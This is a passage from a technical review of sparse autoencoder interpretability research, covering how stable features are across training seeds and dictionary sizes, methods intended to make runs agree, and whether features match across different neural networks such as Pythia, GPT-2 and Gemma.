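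They call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. Across their comparisons in this setting, 45% to 52% of the features were stable and 8% to 10% were unstable. When they trained on ten times as many tokens, the unstable share levelled off at about 8%.

To compare the two groups, they set randomly chosen features to zero and measured the effect on the reconstruction, and on GPT-2's predictions when the reconstruction replaced the real activations. Stable features fire on 0.44% of tokens and unstable ones on 0.18%, so the team removed four unstable features for every stable one. Removing even large numbers of unstable features barely affected the reconstruction and only modestly worsened the predictions. Removing far fewer stable features did much more harm. The features that differ between seeds therefore mostly matter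 little individually.

Stable and unstable features also differ in content. Among features with reasonably accurate automatic explanations, the word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of explanations for unstable features and 11.3% of those for stable ones. For "phrase", the figures were 4.1% and 32.0%. Typical unstable features fire on words beginning with "Tor" or ending in "-el", while typical stable ones fire on reflexive pronouns or the phrase "no longer". Given only a feature's explanation, GPT-5 classified it correctly as stable or unstable 88% of the time, on a test set with equal numbers of each.

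This seems to support natural abstraction, since the first few letters of a word usually carry little information about the rest of a text, but "no longer" doesn't carry much either. The comparison of explanations also doesn't control for frequency, and stable features fire more than twice as often. Peng and colleagues' theory, in which recurrence depends on how common an atom is, predicts the same difference.

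SAE training does not automatically produce stability. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, and the stable group nearly disappeared across a wide range of thresholds. Automatic explanations could still score highly, as Heap and colleagues had also found.

### Unstable features and reproducible subspaces

An unstable feature could be noise, or it could be one of many possible axes for something that every dictionary represents, as in the earlier example of a machine's speed, temperature and pressure. To check for the second possibility, Gerasimov and colleagues compared the span of the unstable features' decoder vectors across seeds.

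The unstable features occupy a somewhat smaller region than the stable ones. In equal-sized samples, the effective rank, which estimates how many dimensions a set of vectors spreads over, was 59% to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions for unstable features and about 80% for stable ones. The main directions of the unstable region in one dictionary described the unstable features of other dictionaries nearly as well as those features' own main directions did. A simple classifier trained to recognise one dictionary's unstable features from their decoder vectors worked almost as well on another dictionary, with an F1 of about 0.7.

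So the unstable features are not scattered at random, but their region is large. It has roughly 450 to 500 effective dimensions, or 59% to 65% of 768, and a random subspace of 500 dimensions would contain about 65% of the squared length of a typical vector. Agreement on a region this size constrains a dictionary far less than agreement on a three-dimensional subspace would. It's also possible that the activations vary mostly along certain directions, and that any dictionary's leftover units gather there.

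The team built a synthetic example with 100 true features in 32 dimensions to show that a shared subspace can cause instability. Eighty features point in unrelated directions, and the other 20 lie in a single plane. Each activation is the sum of eight randomly chosen features. TopK autoencoders recovered the 80 features almost perfectly with every seed. The units for the other 20 reappeared only about 25% of the time, although the subspaces they spanned in different runs were more similar than expected by chance.

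In this example, the seeds agree roughly on the region, but different choices of axes within the plane can't fully explain a figure this low. A random direction in a plane lies within 46 degrees of any given direction about a quarter of the time, so if another dictionary had only eight units scattered around the plane, at least one would match 90% of the time. So either the learned units often point partly out of the plane, for example by mixing in other features, or each dictionary uses very few units for the plane.

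A further procedure partly recovered the 20 true directions from what the SAE failed to reconstruct, but it relied on knowing how many there were. Gerasimov and colleagues say the synthetic example shows one way instability can arise, but doesn't prove that every unstable feature in a language model arises this way.

### Predicting stability from a single run

Training 96 dictionaries takes a lot of compute, so Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to predict from a single dictionary which features would recur in others. Their main experiments used three seeds to train dictionaries of 8,192 features on Pythia-70m, a smaller relative of Pythia-160M. A feature counts as stable if it has a match in both of the other dictionaries and as unstable if it has a match in neither.

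After a billion training tokens, 64% of the features were stable at k = 64, 56% at k = 128 and 3% at k = 256. The last setting is extreme, allowing 256 active features in a space of only 512 dimensions. It also left 69% of the features inactive, and about 16% of the active ones were stable, still far below the other settings. Adjusting the matching threshold for each k, based on how similar unrelated features are, didn't eliminate the difference either.

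For each feature, Lim and colleagues calculated six statistics: how often it fires, how strongly it fires, how much the reconstruction worsens without it, the length of its encoder vector, its encoder offset and its crowding. Crowding is the feature's average cosine similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. They scored each classifier by the probability that it ranks a random stable feature above a random unstable one, so guessing gives 0.5. At k = 64, the score was 0.87 with all six statistics, 0.82 with crowding alone and 0.61 with frequency alone.

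Frequency seems to matter most for very rare features, which may explain why its effect is weaker in Lim and colleagues' results than in *Position*. Lim and colleagues excluded features that fired fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million tokens, or about 76 times per million. In *Position*, average similarity between seeds rises from 0.51 for the rarest features to 0.96 for the most common, but features that fire fewer than 54 times per million account for most of the low scores. Above that rate, average similarity goes from 0.84 to 0.89 for all but 33 of the features. Something other than frequency seems to distinguish stable from unstable features among these more common ones.

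Features with close neighbours were more likely to recur across seeds, which Lim and colleagues had not expected. They had thought that every seed would have to find an isolated direction, while a crowded region would leave room for different axes. They suggest that crowded regions may represent important concepts that always need many units, and that isolated features may be accidents of a particular run.

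A simpler explanation would be that crowding makes a false match easier, because a region full of similar features offers many candidates. The team ran several checks on this:

- They rotated the other dictionary at random, which preserves its crowding but destroys any correspondence with the first. Crowding then predicted which features had the closest matches no better than chance.
- They compared when the matched features fired. The median correlation between a stable feature's activations and its partner's was 0.90, but at most 0.03 for the second-best match.
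- This agreement was strongest for the most crowded features, at 0.95 compared with 0.87 for the most isolated.
- They required a correlation of at least 0.5 as well as similar directions, and the classifier's score didn't change.

These checks make it unlikely that the stable features are only nearby directions in a shared subspace. They provide much less evidence about the unstable features, which by definition have no close match in the retrained dictionary. The evidence from Gerasimov and colleagues concerns those unstable features, so the two results are compatible. It is still somewhat puzzling that unstable features tend to be isolated, because many units dividing up a small subspace should have close neighbours. This is easier to explain if the subspace they share has hundreds of dimensions, which leaves room for them to be far apart.

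A classifier trained on Pythia-70m worked nearly as well on Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m as classifiers trained on those models. On GPT-2 Small, it did worse than chance until Lim and colleagues rescaled the statistics to GPT-2's range. It then scored 0.77, compared with 0.82 for a classifier trained on GPT-2. The statistics associated with stability seem to be similar across these models, but the team tested only TopK autoencoders at one layer of each.

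### Why the headline figures differ

Four of these studies trained dictionaries on Pythia-160M, two of them on a version of the model whose training text had duplicates removed. Their results look inconsistent:

| Study | Dictionary | What counts as recurring | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Feedforward block, 32,768 features | Encoder and decoder match in one other run | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | Layer 7, 16,384 features | Decoder match in at least 95% of other runs | 51% |
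| Lim and colleagues | Layer 6, 12,288 features | Decoder match in both other runs | 67% |
| *Position* | Layer 8, 16,384 features | Average decoder similarity, no threshold | 0.80 |

The matching rules can give different results for the same feature. A feature that reappears in 90% of runs has an 81% chance of appearing in both of two other runs, so Lim and colleagues would usually call it stable. It has only about a 3% chance of appearing in at least 95% of 95 other runs. The 42% figure is low even though a feature has to match in only one other run, which suggests that the additional encoder requirement, the larger dictionary or the different part of the network reduces it. Nobody has varied these separately, so we can't say how much each contributes.

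The stable share also depends heavily on the choice of SAE. In the GPT-2 comparisons by Gerasimov and colleagues, it fell from 62% to 50% as k rose from 32 to 80. With a ReLU and an L1 penalty, at a sparsity close to k = 64, 81% of features were stable and only 0.3% were unstable. However, the reconstruction explained 83% of the variance instead of 89%.

The unstable share also varies by model and layer. In GPT-2, it fell from 22% at layer 4 to 3% at layer 10. In Gemma-2-2B, it was below 5% at every layer tested. In Pythia-160M at layer 7, it rose from 10% to 47% when the dictionary grew from 32,768 features to 65,536, so an average over a few models could be misleading.

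The lowest figures come from a very different kind of network. In *PHYSSAE*, Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) trained ReLU+L1 autoencoders on small networks that solve equations from physics. Matched features had an average similarity across seeds of between 0.33 and 0.37, and only 1% to 2% of features reached 0.7. A rough calculation gives about 0.25 for two random dictionaries of the same size, so these dictionaries were barely related. Between 77 and 141 features were active at a time in a 128-dimensional space, which is hardly sparse. An L1 penalty evidently doesn't ensure stability if it leaves this many features active.

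All these figures probably overstate how well fully independent attempts would agree. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all gave every run the same activations in the same order. Lim and colleagues point out that this probably makes the dictionaries easier to match, and they haven't tested whether stability survives a different order. Researchers working independently would usually also use different text.

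Sometimes SAEs share their starting weights as well. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope began from the same seed. They suspect that the shared seed explains much of another study's success in matching features between adjacent layers of the Gemma 2 models.

### A stable core with a partly structured remainder

The results don't support the view that dictionary features are arbitrary in general. If they were, a feature would be about as likely to reappear in another run as a random direction, and matched features would not fire on the same tokens with a correlation of 0.90. The view fits only dictionaries with very many active features relative to the number of dimensions, such as Lim and colleagues' dictionary at k = 256 and those of Patil and colleagues.

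A stable core of features with a less stable remainder describes the language-model results better. It explains why 35% of features appeared in only one of nine runs, where equal chances of reappearing would give 1.3%, and why most of the reappearance rates in GPT-2 lie near the extremes. The core also carries most of the information that the SAE captures. Its size depends on the type of SAE, so it isn't a fixed property of the network. For the same layer of GPT-2 and the same dictionary size, it ranges from about half to four fifths of the features.

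The remainder seems to have several sources. Some of it probably reflects different axes for a shared subspace, but the only evidence for this in language models is a large region that is roughly the same across seeds, and the synthetic example suggests that a shared region is only part of the explanation. Some of it may come from spare units that duplicate features in different ways, as in the dictionaries with 160 units for 80 true features. The rest includes understandable features that another run lacked room for or happened not to learn.

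This affects how much a concept's failure to recur should count against it. A researcher who finds a feature for country names in Supreme Court citations in one dictionary has learned that the network's activations contain that information. If the feature is absent from a second dictionary, the training procedure doesn't reliably give it a unit, but several other features in that dictionary could still carry the information together. Condensation suggests testing for this by predicting a feature from a small group of features in the other dictionary, but none of these studies reports that test.

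## Changing the dictionary's size and training method

The natural abstraction hypothesis has implications for how a dictionary should change with size. If there were one right list of concepts, a small dictionary would hold the most useful ones, and a larger dictionary would keep those and add more. If the larger dictionary instead divides the same material differently, the units in both depend partly on the size the researcher chose.

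### Moving features between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues tested this with a method called SAE stitching. Each active feature adds its own part to the reconstruction, so researchers can move a feature from one dictionary to another. The team trained eight dictionaries on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, doubling the size each time from 768 features to 98,304. They also used two Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 features.

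Adding a feature from a larger dictionary to a smaller one lowers the reconstruction error if the feature carries information that the smaller dictionary lacks. If the smaller dictionary already represents that information, including it twice raises the error. Testing every combination would take too much computation, so the team sorted features by direction. They counted a feature as novel if its cosine similarity to every feature in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7, and otherwise as a different version of existing features. In GPT-2, features below 0.7 tended to reduce the error when added one at a time. In Gemma the threshold was 0.4, so no single threshold identifies "the same feature" in every model.

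Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest GPT-2 dictionary, 657 had no close match in the smallest. Adding them to the smallest reduced its error by almost 10%. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts in the smallest dictionary have a similarity of only about 0.3. The smallest dictionary's error is 0.59 higher on inputs where this feature fires than on other inputs, compared with 0.29 higher for the dictionary that contains the feature. Small dictionaries therefore miss some information altogether. The difference in size explains most of the mismatch, since 94% of features had a match when the dictionaries compared were the same size.

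The larger dictionary would also find novel features if there were one right list of concepts, but its other 879 features are harder to reconcile with such a list. If it had kept the smaller dictionary's 768 features and used the rest of its capacity for new ones, only 768 features would have had a match. At least 111 extra features therefore cover material that the smaller dictionary already covered.

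Leask and colleagues then swapped the re-cut features. They linked features in the two dictionaries whenever their similarity exceeded the threshold, then replaced the smaller dictionary's features in each connected group with the larger dictionary's. The swaps almost always reduced the number of active features but had mixed effects on the error, so the larger dictionary mostly describes the same material more sparsely. In some groups, one feature of the smaller dictionary had split into several narrower ones. In others, one feature of the larger dictionary was similar to several in the smaller one, which suggests that it combines them.

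### Breaking features into further features

To look for combinations directly, Leask and colleagues trained a "meta-SAE", a sparse autoencoder whose training data are the decoder directions of another sparse autoencoder. They trained it on the 49,152 directions of one GPT-2 dictionary. The meta-SAE had 2,304 features, of which about four were active for each direction.

One feature in the original dictionary fires on Albert Einstein. The meta-SAE decomposes its direction into features for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, Germany, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. To test whether such decompositions are informative in general, the team gave GPT-4o-mini the explanations of the meta-SAE features active on a given direction and asked which of five dictionary features they described. It chose correctly 73% of the time on a random sample of 1,000, compared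 with 20% for guessing.

The meta-SAE's features also resembled those of an ordinary dictionary of 3,072 features trained on GPT-2's activations. Replacing the meta-SAE's directions with their nearest equivalents from an ordinary dictionary of similar size, and retraining the encoder, made its reconstructions only slightly worse. Training on activations and training on the directions of a far larger dictionary therefore produced much the same coarse features. This is mild evidence that the coarse level is reproducible, although both methods start with activations from the same layer.

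Leask and colleagues conclude that features in large dictionaries are often not atomic. Their decompositions are incomplete, since the meta-SAE explains only 55% of the variance in the directions, and the rest may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. A vector that splits into parts can still represent a natural latent. For example, a reader can tell whom a biography is about from either half, whether or not the network's direction for that person is close to its direction for scientists. The result is evidence against a unique list of indivisible units, but much weaker evidence against the claim that different minds share the concept of Einstein.

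The study covers two models and no very large dictionaries, and it leaves open whether canonical units exist. The sparsity penalty used to train its GPT-2 dictionaries favours combined features. The study recommends choosing a dictionary size to suit the task. In tests of how well a single feature could detect a known property, such as the sentiment of a review, the best size varied by dataset.

### Feature splitting and concepts at several grains

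Feature splitting occurs when a larger dictionary has several narrower features in place of one feature in a smaller dictionary. In the standard example, from Bricken and colleagues, a small dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as ordinary characters. A larger dictionary had three base64 features: one that fired on letters, one on digits and one on sections that encode ordinary text.

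A calculation with made-up numbers shows why this happens. Suppose there are three types of base64 token. Every token's activation has a component of length 1 along a shared direction b and a component of length 0.5 along a direction specific to its type, and all four directions are perpendicular. A single feature along b misses the second component, which is 20% of the activation's squared length. A larger dictionary could keep this feature and add one for each type, but each token would then need two active features, with an L1 penalty of 1.5. The dictionary could instead have three features, each pointing along the full activation of one type. Each token would then need only one active feature, with a penalty of about 1.12, so the L1 penalty favours dropping the general feature.

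Each of the three new features has a cosine similarity of 0.89 to the old one. Under the usual threshold of 0.7, a researcher would count the base64 feature as surviving in the larger dictionary, although no single feature there fires on all base64 text. Some of the features that Peng and colleagues found in every larger dictionary could have survived only in this sense.

Proponents of natural abstraction can reply that the world has concepts at several levels of detail, so a larger dictionary should find more specific ones. Natural latents are consistent with this reply, because the choice of observables determines how specific the latent is. Two passages from any base64 file share the fact that they are base64, while two passages that both consist of digits share something more specific. Splitting also preserves the information about the general concept, since a token is base64 exactly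 when one of the three narrower features fires.

The reply works for splitting, but it weakens the prediction. If every feature, however broad or narrow, counts as a concept at some level of detail, then almost no result from a larger dictionary could count against the hypothesis. A hierarchy of concepts does rule out categories that cut across each other. For example, one dictionary might divide base64 into letters and digits while another divides it at a different place in the alphabet, so that neither division refines the other. Researchers could test for this by checking whether each feature in the larger dictionary fires only where some feature, or some fixed combination of features, fires in the smaller one.

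The reply is less convincing for combined features. A hierarchy in which concepts can have several parents can include "blue square" under both "blue thing" and "square". But when colour and shape vary independently, as in the earlier example where nine combined features replace six simple ones, the sparsity penalty explains the combined features better than the structure of the world does.

Nested dictionaries test the reply more directly because their training covers several levels of detail. A Matryoshka SAE has to reconstruct the activation several times, using only the first few features, then progressively more of them, and finally all of them. Early features have to be useful without the later ones, which encourages them to represent general concepts and discourages specific features from firing in place of general ones. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*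 (2025) reports a synthetic test in which some features occur only when a parent feature is present. An ordinary SAE showed feature absorption, while the nested one recovered the true features.

According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), nested dictionaries showed substantially less splitting, absorption and combination on Gemma-2-2B than other designs, with competitive reconstruction, but nesting does not remove these problems entirely. The results suggest that some splitting is a side effect of the usual objective. They don't show that the levels are real, because the researcher decides where each stretch of the list ends, which helps determine which features count as general.

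### Methods that make runs agree more

Nesting was meant to improve the features. Other methods aim, at least in part, to increase agreement between training runs, and each method's drawbacks matter as much as its gains.

Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, extend nesting to a strict order in which every feature has its own place. They prove that this removes the ambiguity about order when the dictionary is otherwise unique, and report better consistency than nested dictionaries on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-70M. Researchers already ignore order when they match features between runs, so the proof addresses disagreement that the usual measurements don't count. Any gain after matching must come from the order's effect on which features the SAE learns.

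**Penalising large weights.** *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* adds the sum of the squared weights to the loss. In the language-model tests, the decoder directions all have length 1, so the penalty affects only the encoder. It pushes a feature's encoder weights towards zero unless the feature reduces the reconstruction error enough to offset the penalty. With TopK autoencoders on Pythia-70M, the penalty raised the share of active features that recurred across three seeds, matching in both encoder and decoder, from under 2% to about 35%.

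The penalty left only 1,699 of 16,384 features active at k = 40. The share of features that recurred rose from 2% to 35%, but their number rose only from about 330 to about 600. The initial 2% was also far below most of Lim and colleagues' results for the same model, which came from other settings and a more lenient rule. Of 300 randomly chosen surviving features, 115 had no valid automatic explanation, whereas without the penalty all 300 had one.

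Among features with an explanation, adding the feature's direction to the network during text generation changed the output in the expected way 13.0% of the time, up from 6.3%. Counting every feature without an explanation as a failure would lower the 13.0% to 8%. The experimenters suspect that the penalty mostly works by finding a suitable dictionary size. Training an ordinary dictionary with about 1,500 features would test this, but they left it to future work.

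**Combining several dictionaries.** *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2025) combines eight SAEs in two ways. Bagging trains them separately from different seeds and averages their reconstructions, which amounts to joining their feature lists. Boosting trains them one after another, each on the error left by the ones before. On Pythia-160M, the average best-match similarity between repeated runs was 0.731 for bagging and 0.680 for boosting, compared with 0.204 for a single SAE with as many features as all eight together.

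But one member of the ensemble, trained alone, already scored 0.677. Most of the gap therefore comes from the instability of the large SAE, which also had more active features per token than a single member. Boosting adds almost nothing. The small gain from bagging could come from the measurement, which takes each feature's best match anywhere in the four other runs. With bagging, those runs contain 32 dictionaries instead of four, so each feature has more candidates for a close match even though no individual dictionary is more stable.

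Bagging also takes eight times as much training and produces redundant features. When Gadgil and colleagues tried to remove gender information from a classifier by deleting 20 features, bagging did worse than a single SAE, probably because it had more than 20 features for gender. Selecting features from a pool works better than keeping all of them. Gerasimov and colleagues built dictionaries from the features that recurred most often across seeds and lost no explained variance.

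**Training on the network's own text.** *FaithfulSAE* (2025) proposes that dictionaries are less stable when their training text contains material the network doesn't model well. It trained SAEs for two Pythia models on text generated by a language model. These SAEs shared more features across seeds than SAEs trained on a mixture of datasets or on instructions. The effect was larger when the text came from the network under study than when it came from another model, even another Pythia model trained on the same data. SAEs trained this way probably miss some features, because a network seldom writes about some things it can recognise. Their agreement across seeds is also stronger evidence about the network than about the world, since the network supplied both the activations and the text.

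**Tying directions to data points.** *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) requires every dictionary direction to be a weighted average of real activations, or to lie within a small distance of one. To make the method scale, it replaces the full set of activations with 32,000 cluster centres. On the image model DINOv2, the average similarity between dictionaries from different runs rose from 0.542 for a TopK autoencoder to 0.927 with this constraint, while the variance explained fell only from 89.5% to 89.3%.

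Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, traced this agreement to the starting point. Each direction in the archetypal dictionary starts as one of the cluster centres, and every run uses the same centres, so the dictionaries are identical before training begins. They measured the average cosine distance (1 minus the similarity) between two trained dictionaries, after one-to-one matching, with and without the constraint:

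| Condition | Distance, DINOv2 | Distance, Pythia-160M | Variance explained, Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.433 | 0.200 | 94% |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 0.170 | 76% |
| TopK, shared start | 0.068 | 0.112 | 91% |

Dictionaries that started identical agreed more closely when trained without the archetypal constraint than with it. On Pythia-160M, archetypal dictionaries that started identical ended almost as far apart as ordinary dictionaries that started from unrelated random directions. In a separate experiment, Brzozowski and Chung gave the archetypal dictionaries different random starts. The distance between runs, measured by matching each feature to its closest counterpart, fell from 0.88 to 0.35 over 50 million tokens, while ordinary TopK dictionaries reached 0.17.

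They also found that activations share a large common offset, which makes the cluster centres point in similar directions. On Pythia-160M, the average similarity between different centres was 0.36, and it fell to about zero once they subtracted the mean. Fel and colleagues say they standardised their activations, which would remove the offset, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code. It is unclear how much this affects the published 0.927. Brzozowski and Chung tested only one class of images and one layer of one language model, and they did not search over settings, so the constraint might still help elsewhere.

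**Linking the encoder to the decoder.** In *Aligned Training* (2026), the same two researchers instead require the dot product of each feature's encoder and decoder vectors to equal 1, so that, apart from the offset, a feature's reading matches the strength at which it is present. On Gemma-2-2B, with a dictionary of about 65,000 features, runs with this constraint were closer to each other throughout training than ordinary runs were. In *Ablating Archetypes* they say that it also improves reconstruction and leaves fewer inactive features. That would give it the smallest trade-off of these methods, but nobody else appears to have confirmed these improvements.

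### What induced agreement proves

High agreement between training runs is informative only if the method could have produced disagreement. A method that ignored the activations and returned the same list of features every time would produce perfect agreement. Mutual feature regularisation, which *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* describes, is an extreme case because it trains several SAEs in parallel and encourages them to learn similar features. Their similarity afterwards mainly shows that the regularisation worked.

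Brzozowski and Chung distinguish stability, where runs agree at the end of training, from stabilisation, where runs start apart and converge. They recommend plotting the distance between runs throughout training. If the distance starts high and falls, this shows that something is making the runs converge. If it is zero from the start, the comparison can't test for this.

Different runs can learn the same features because of the training method. For example, the L1 penalty could lead every run to learn the same cat+car mixture. A weight penalty could also make runs agree by removing the features on which seeds disagree, including rare but real concepts. Convergence shows that the activations and the training rule together favour one answer, but it can't separate their contributions.

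Comparing dictionaries trained under different constraints would help to separate features of the network from products of the training method. Suppose a feature from a weight-penalised dictionary also appears in a nested dictionary and an ordinary one, each trained from its own random start. No single constraint can then be responsible for it, although all three dictionaries still assume sparse directions. If the feature appears only under the weight penalty, the penalty may be responsible. Another control is to train dictionaries with the same method on a network with random weights. Gerasimov and colleagues found that ordinary TopK autoencoders lost nearly all their stable features on such a network. If agreement between dictionaries stays high there under a particular constraint, the constraint itself is producing the agreement.

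The most direct check compares the dictionary with something already known about the network. For each direction that an image classifier uses to decide on a class, Fel and colleagues measured how closely the best-matching dictionary feature aligned with it. For their largest dictionaries on ResNet50, the average alignment was 0.62 with the relaxed archetypal constraint and 0.31 without it. They also trained SAEs on collages of four objects drawn from between 9 and 20 types, and measured how accurately a single feature could detect whether a given type was present. On DINOv2, the accuracy was 94% with the constraint and 81% for an ordinary TopK autoencoder. A feature that never fired would score between 56% and 80%, depending on the number of types, so the ordinary autoencoder had learned little about individual objects.

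These results are better evidence for archetypal dictionaries than the dictionaries' agreement across seeds. Brzozowski and Chung leave open whether the constraint has benefits beyond stability, and they tested the shared starting point only for its effect on agreement and reconstruction. Starting an ordinary SAE from the same cluster centres and repeating both of Fel and colleagues' tests would show whether the constraint or the centres produced these results.

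If a feature passes, that would show only that the network represents or uses it. Testing whether the feature also stands for a shared concept of the world requires evidence from outside the activations, such as the two-halves check for redundancy.

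## Comparing features across different models

A second network can also supply evidence from outside the first network's activations. It tests convergence more directly than a dictionary retrained on the first network does, because it is a separate learner. A feature that appears in both networks is harder to dismiss as an accident of one training run.

A feature in one network's dictionary may be missing from another's because the second network lacks the concept, or because SAE training didn't give the concept a unit. Paulo and Belrose found an overlap of 42% between two dictionaries for the same network, so an overlap of 40% between two networks might mean the networks agree as closely as the method can detect. To know how high the overlap between networks could be, researchers need to measure the overlap between dictionaries for the same network with the same matching rule.

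### Different coordinates

Cosine similarity can compare features from two dictionaries of the same network because both describe one activation space, but different networks have separate spaces. Suppose network A represents a token with the activation h, and network B represents it with Rh, where R is a rotation, a matrix that changes directions but preserves lengths and the angles between vectors. If B's later weights undo the rotation, the two networks produce identical outputs. A feature with direction d in A has direction Rd in B, and for a random rotation in 512 dimensions, the cosine similarity between d and Rd is typically about 0.04 in magnitude. Comparing the dictionaries directly would therefore suggest that the networks have nothing in common, even though their features are identical. If the networks have different widths, such as Gemma-2-2B with 2,304 dimensions and Gemma-2-9B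 with 3,584, the cosine similarity between their features is undefined.

Researchers have several ways around this:

- They can ignore directions and compare how the two networks arrange the same inputs, such as which images each network places close together.
- They can run both networks on the same text, record how strongly each feature fires on each token, and pair the features whose strengths rise and fall together.
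- They can fit a rotation. With both networks' activations for the same tokens in matrices A and B, one row per token, they look for the R that minimises ‖BR − A‖². This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and it has an exact solution: if BᵀA has the singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ, then R = UVᵀ.
- They can train one dictionary on both networks, so that each feature has a direction in each space from the start.

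### The Platonic representation hypothesis

The best-known work on convergence compares how networks arrange inputs. Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that networks trained with different data, objectives and even kinds of input converge toward one statistical model of reality. In one test, they took captioned images, found each image's k nearest neighbours in a vision model's space and its caption's k nearest neighbours in a language model's space, and measured how much the two sets overlapped. The overlap was larger for more capable models.

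*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two reasons why larger models can look more similar when they are not. The first is width, which affects global measures such as centered kernel alignment (CKA). CKA compares two networks by tabulating the similarity between every pair of inputs in each network and measuring how closely the tables agree, on a scale from 0 to 1. For random activations that vary equally in all d dimensions, a short calculation gives an expected CKA of about d/(n + d) with n inputs. With 1,000 inputs, two unrelated networks would score about 0.09 if each had 100 dimensions and 0.5 if each had 1,000. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, so the effect is smaller, but it still grows with model size.

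Network depth can also inflate similarity scores. Researchers rarely know which layers to compare, so they try every pair and report the highest score. Two 12-layer networks give 144 scores and two 48-layer networks give 2,304. The maximum tends to rise with the number of scores, even if all of them are due to chance.

The width problem affects neighbour overlap much less. With 10 neighbours and 1,000 inputs, chance overlap is about 1%, whatever the number of dimensions.

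To correct for chance, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the inputs of one network, so that each image is paired with a random caption, and recalculate the final score, including the search for the best pair of layers. They repeat this many times to find the range of scores that unrelated inputs produce. They then set any real score below a high quantile of the shuffled scores to zero, and rescale the rest so that a perfect match still scores 1. After this calibration, most of the convergence on global measures disappeared. The overlap between neighbours in vision and language models remained significant, but the agreement in the distances to those neighbours did not. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a narrower "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which inputs are near each other.

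That correction may remove too much. Suppose a small model has a raw score of 0.30 and a chance threshold of 0.10, and a large one has a raw score of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.25. The rescaled scores are 0.22 and 0.20, so the score now falls with model size instead of rising. The search for the best layers is also repeated after each shuffle, so the threshold can come from different layers than the real score. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found that calibration changed the trend of CKA with model size in the LLaMA-1 family from 0.68 to −0.85, and that they could predict this drop from the features of single models. When they fixed the layer instead of searching for the best one, and prepared the activations as Huh and colleagues had, calibration did not reverse the trend at either the middle or the last layer. They consider global convergence an open question.

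Shi and colleagues also respond to Koepke and colleagues (2026), who found that neighbour overlap collapses on larger sets of inputs unless k, the number of neighbours compared, grows in proportion. This happens partly because adding inputs brings the nearest neighbours closer. Among a thousand photographs, a dog's ten nearest neighbours may be other dogs, while among a million they may be dogs of the same breed in the same pose. Two networks can agree on which photographs show dogs but disagree on which of those dogs are most alike. This fits the idea that networks share broad concepts, but it also means that an overlap figure depends on the number of inputs and the choice of k.

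Even if we knew how similar networks are globally, we would learn little about whether they share features. Suppose two networks each have one direction for whether an image shows an animal and another for whether it was taken outdoors, and that the two properties are independent and equally common. Network A represents the first at strength ±3 and the second at ±1, and network B does the reverse. The networks have exactly the same features, but their CKA is 18/82, or 0.22. In both networks, each image's nearest neighbours are still the images that match it on both properties, so local similarity remains high. The natural latent theorem identifies variables only up to relabelling, so it doesn't predict that distances between images will match across networks.

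### Pairing features by when they fire

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether features relate to one another in the same way in different language models, even if their directions differ. They used pairs of models with the same tokenizer, such as Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m, so that each token in one model corresponded to a token in the other.

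They matched each feature in one dictionary to the feature in the other whose activations correlated with it most strongly. They then discarded pairs whose strongest activations were on punctuation, spaces or end-of-text markers, pairs whose top five tokens shared no keyword, and cases where several features had the same partner. Typically about 20% of the pairs remained.

They compared the decoder vectors of the remaining pairs in two ways. Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) reduces each set of vectors to its main dimensions and finds the linear combinations of the two sets that correlate most strongly. Its score is the average of these correlations, which doesn't change if either set of vectors is rotated. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures the distance between every two features in one dictionary and checks whether the distances between their partners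 have the same ranking.

As a control, they paired the same features at random and calculated both scores again. The clearest result came from the middle layers of the two Gemma 2 models:

| Gemma-2-2B layer 11 and Gemma-2-9B layer 21 | Matched pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| SVCCA | 0.70 | 0.009 |
| RSA | 0.195 | 0.0004 |

SVCCA allows any linear map between the spaces, whereas RSA requires the distances to agree. So a linear map can largely align the spaces of the matched features, but the distances between features agree only weakly. Scores were lower in early and late layers, and the first layer never showed significant similarity. For Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B, compared at one late layer, only 7% of the pairs survived the filters and SVCCA was 0.3.

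Groups of features with related meanings also matched. Between Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m, 24 features for emotions scored 0.83, compared with 0.15 for the same features in shuffled order. Features for countries scored 0.72 between the Pythia models but only 0.39 between Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B, which was not significantly above the shuffled score of 0.17. The shuffled scores rise as the groups shrink, from 0.05 for 228 features to 0.15 for 24. Gröger and colleagues describe the same effect of having few samples in many dimensions, and comparing against the shuffled scores corrects for it here.

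The random pairs show that the matching matters, but they don't correct for how Lan and colleagues chose the matched pairs. They kept only pairs with a keyword in common, so the remaining fifth consists of features already likely to agree. The sample was also small, at 22,500 tokens for the Gemma models. A feature that fires on one token in 10,000 would fire about twice in that sample, and its best match among 16,384 candidates could easily be a coincidence. The result is good evidence that a subset of features has matching relations in two models, but it doesn't show how large that subset is. Lan and colleagues conclude that a notable fraction of features are specific to particular SAEs.

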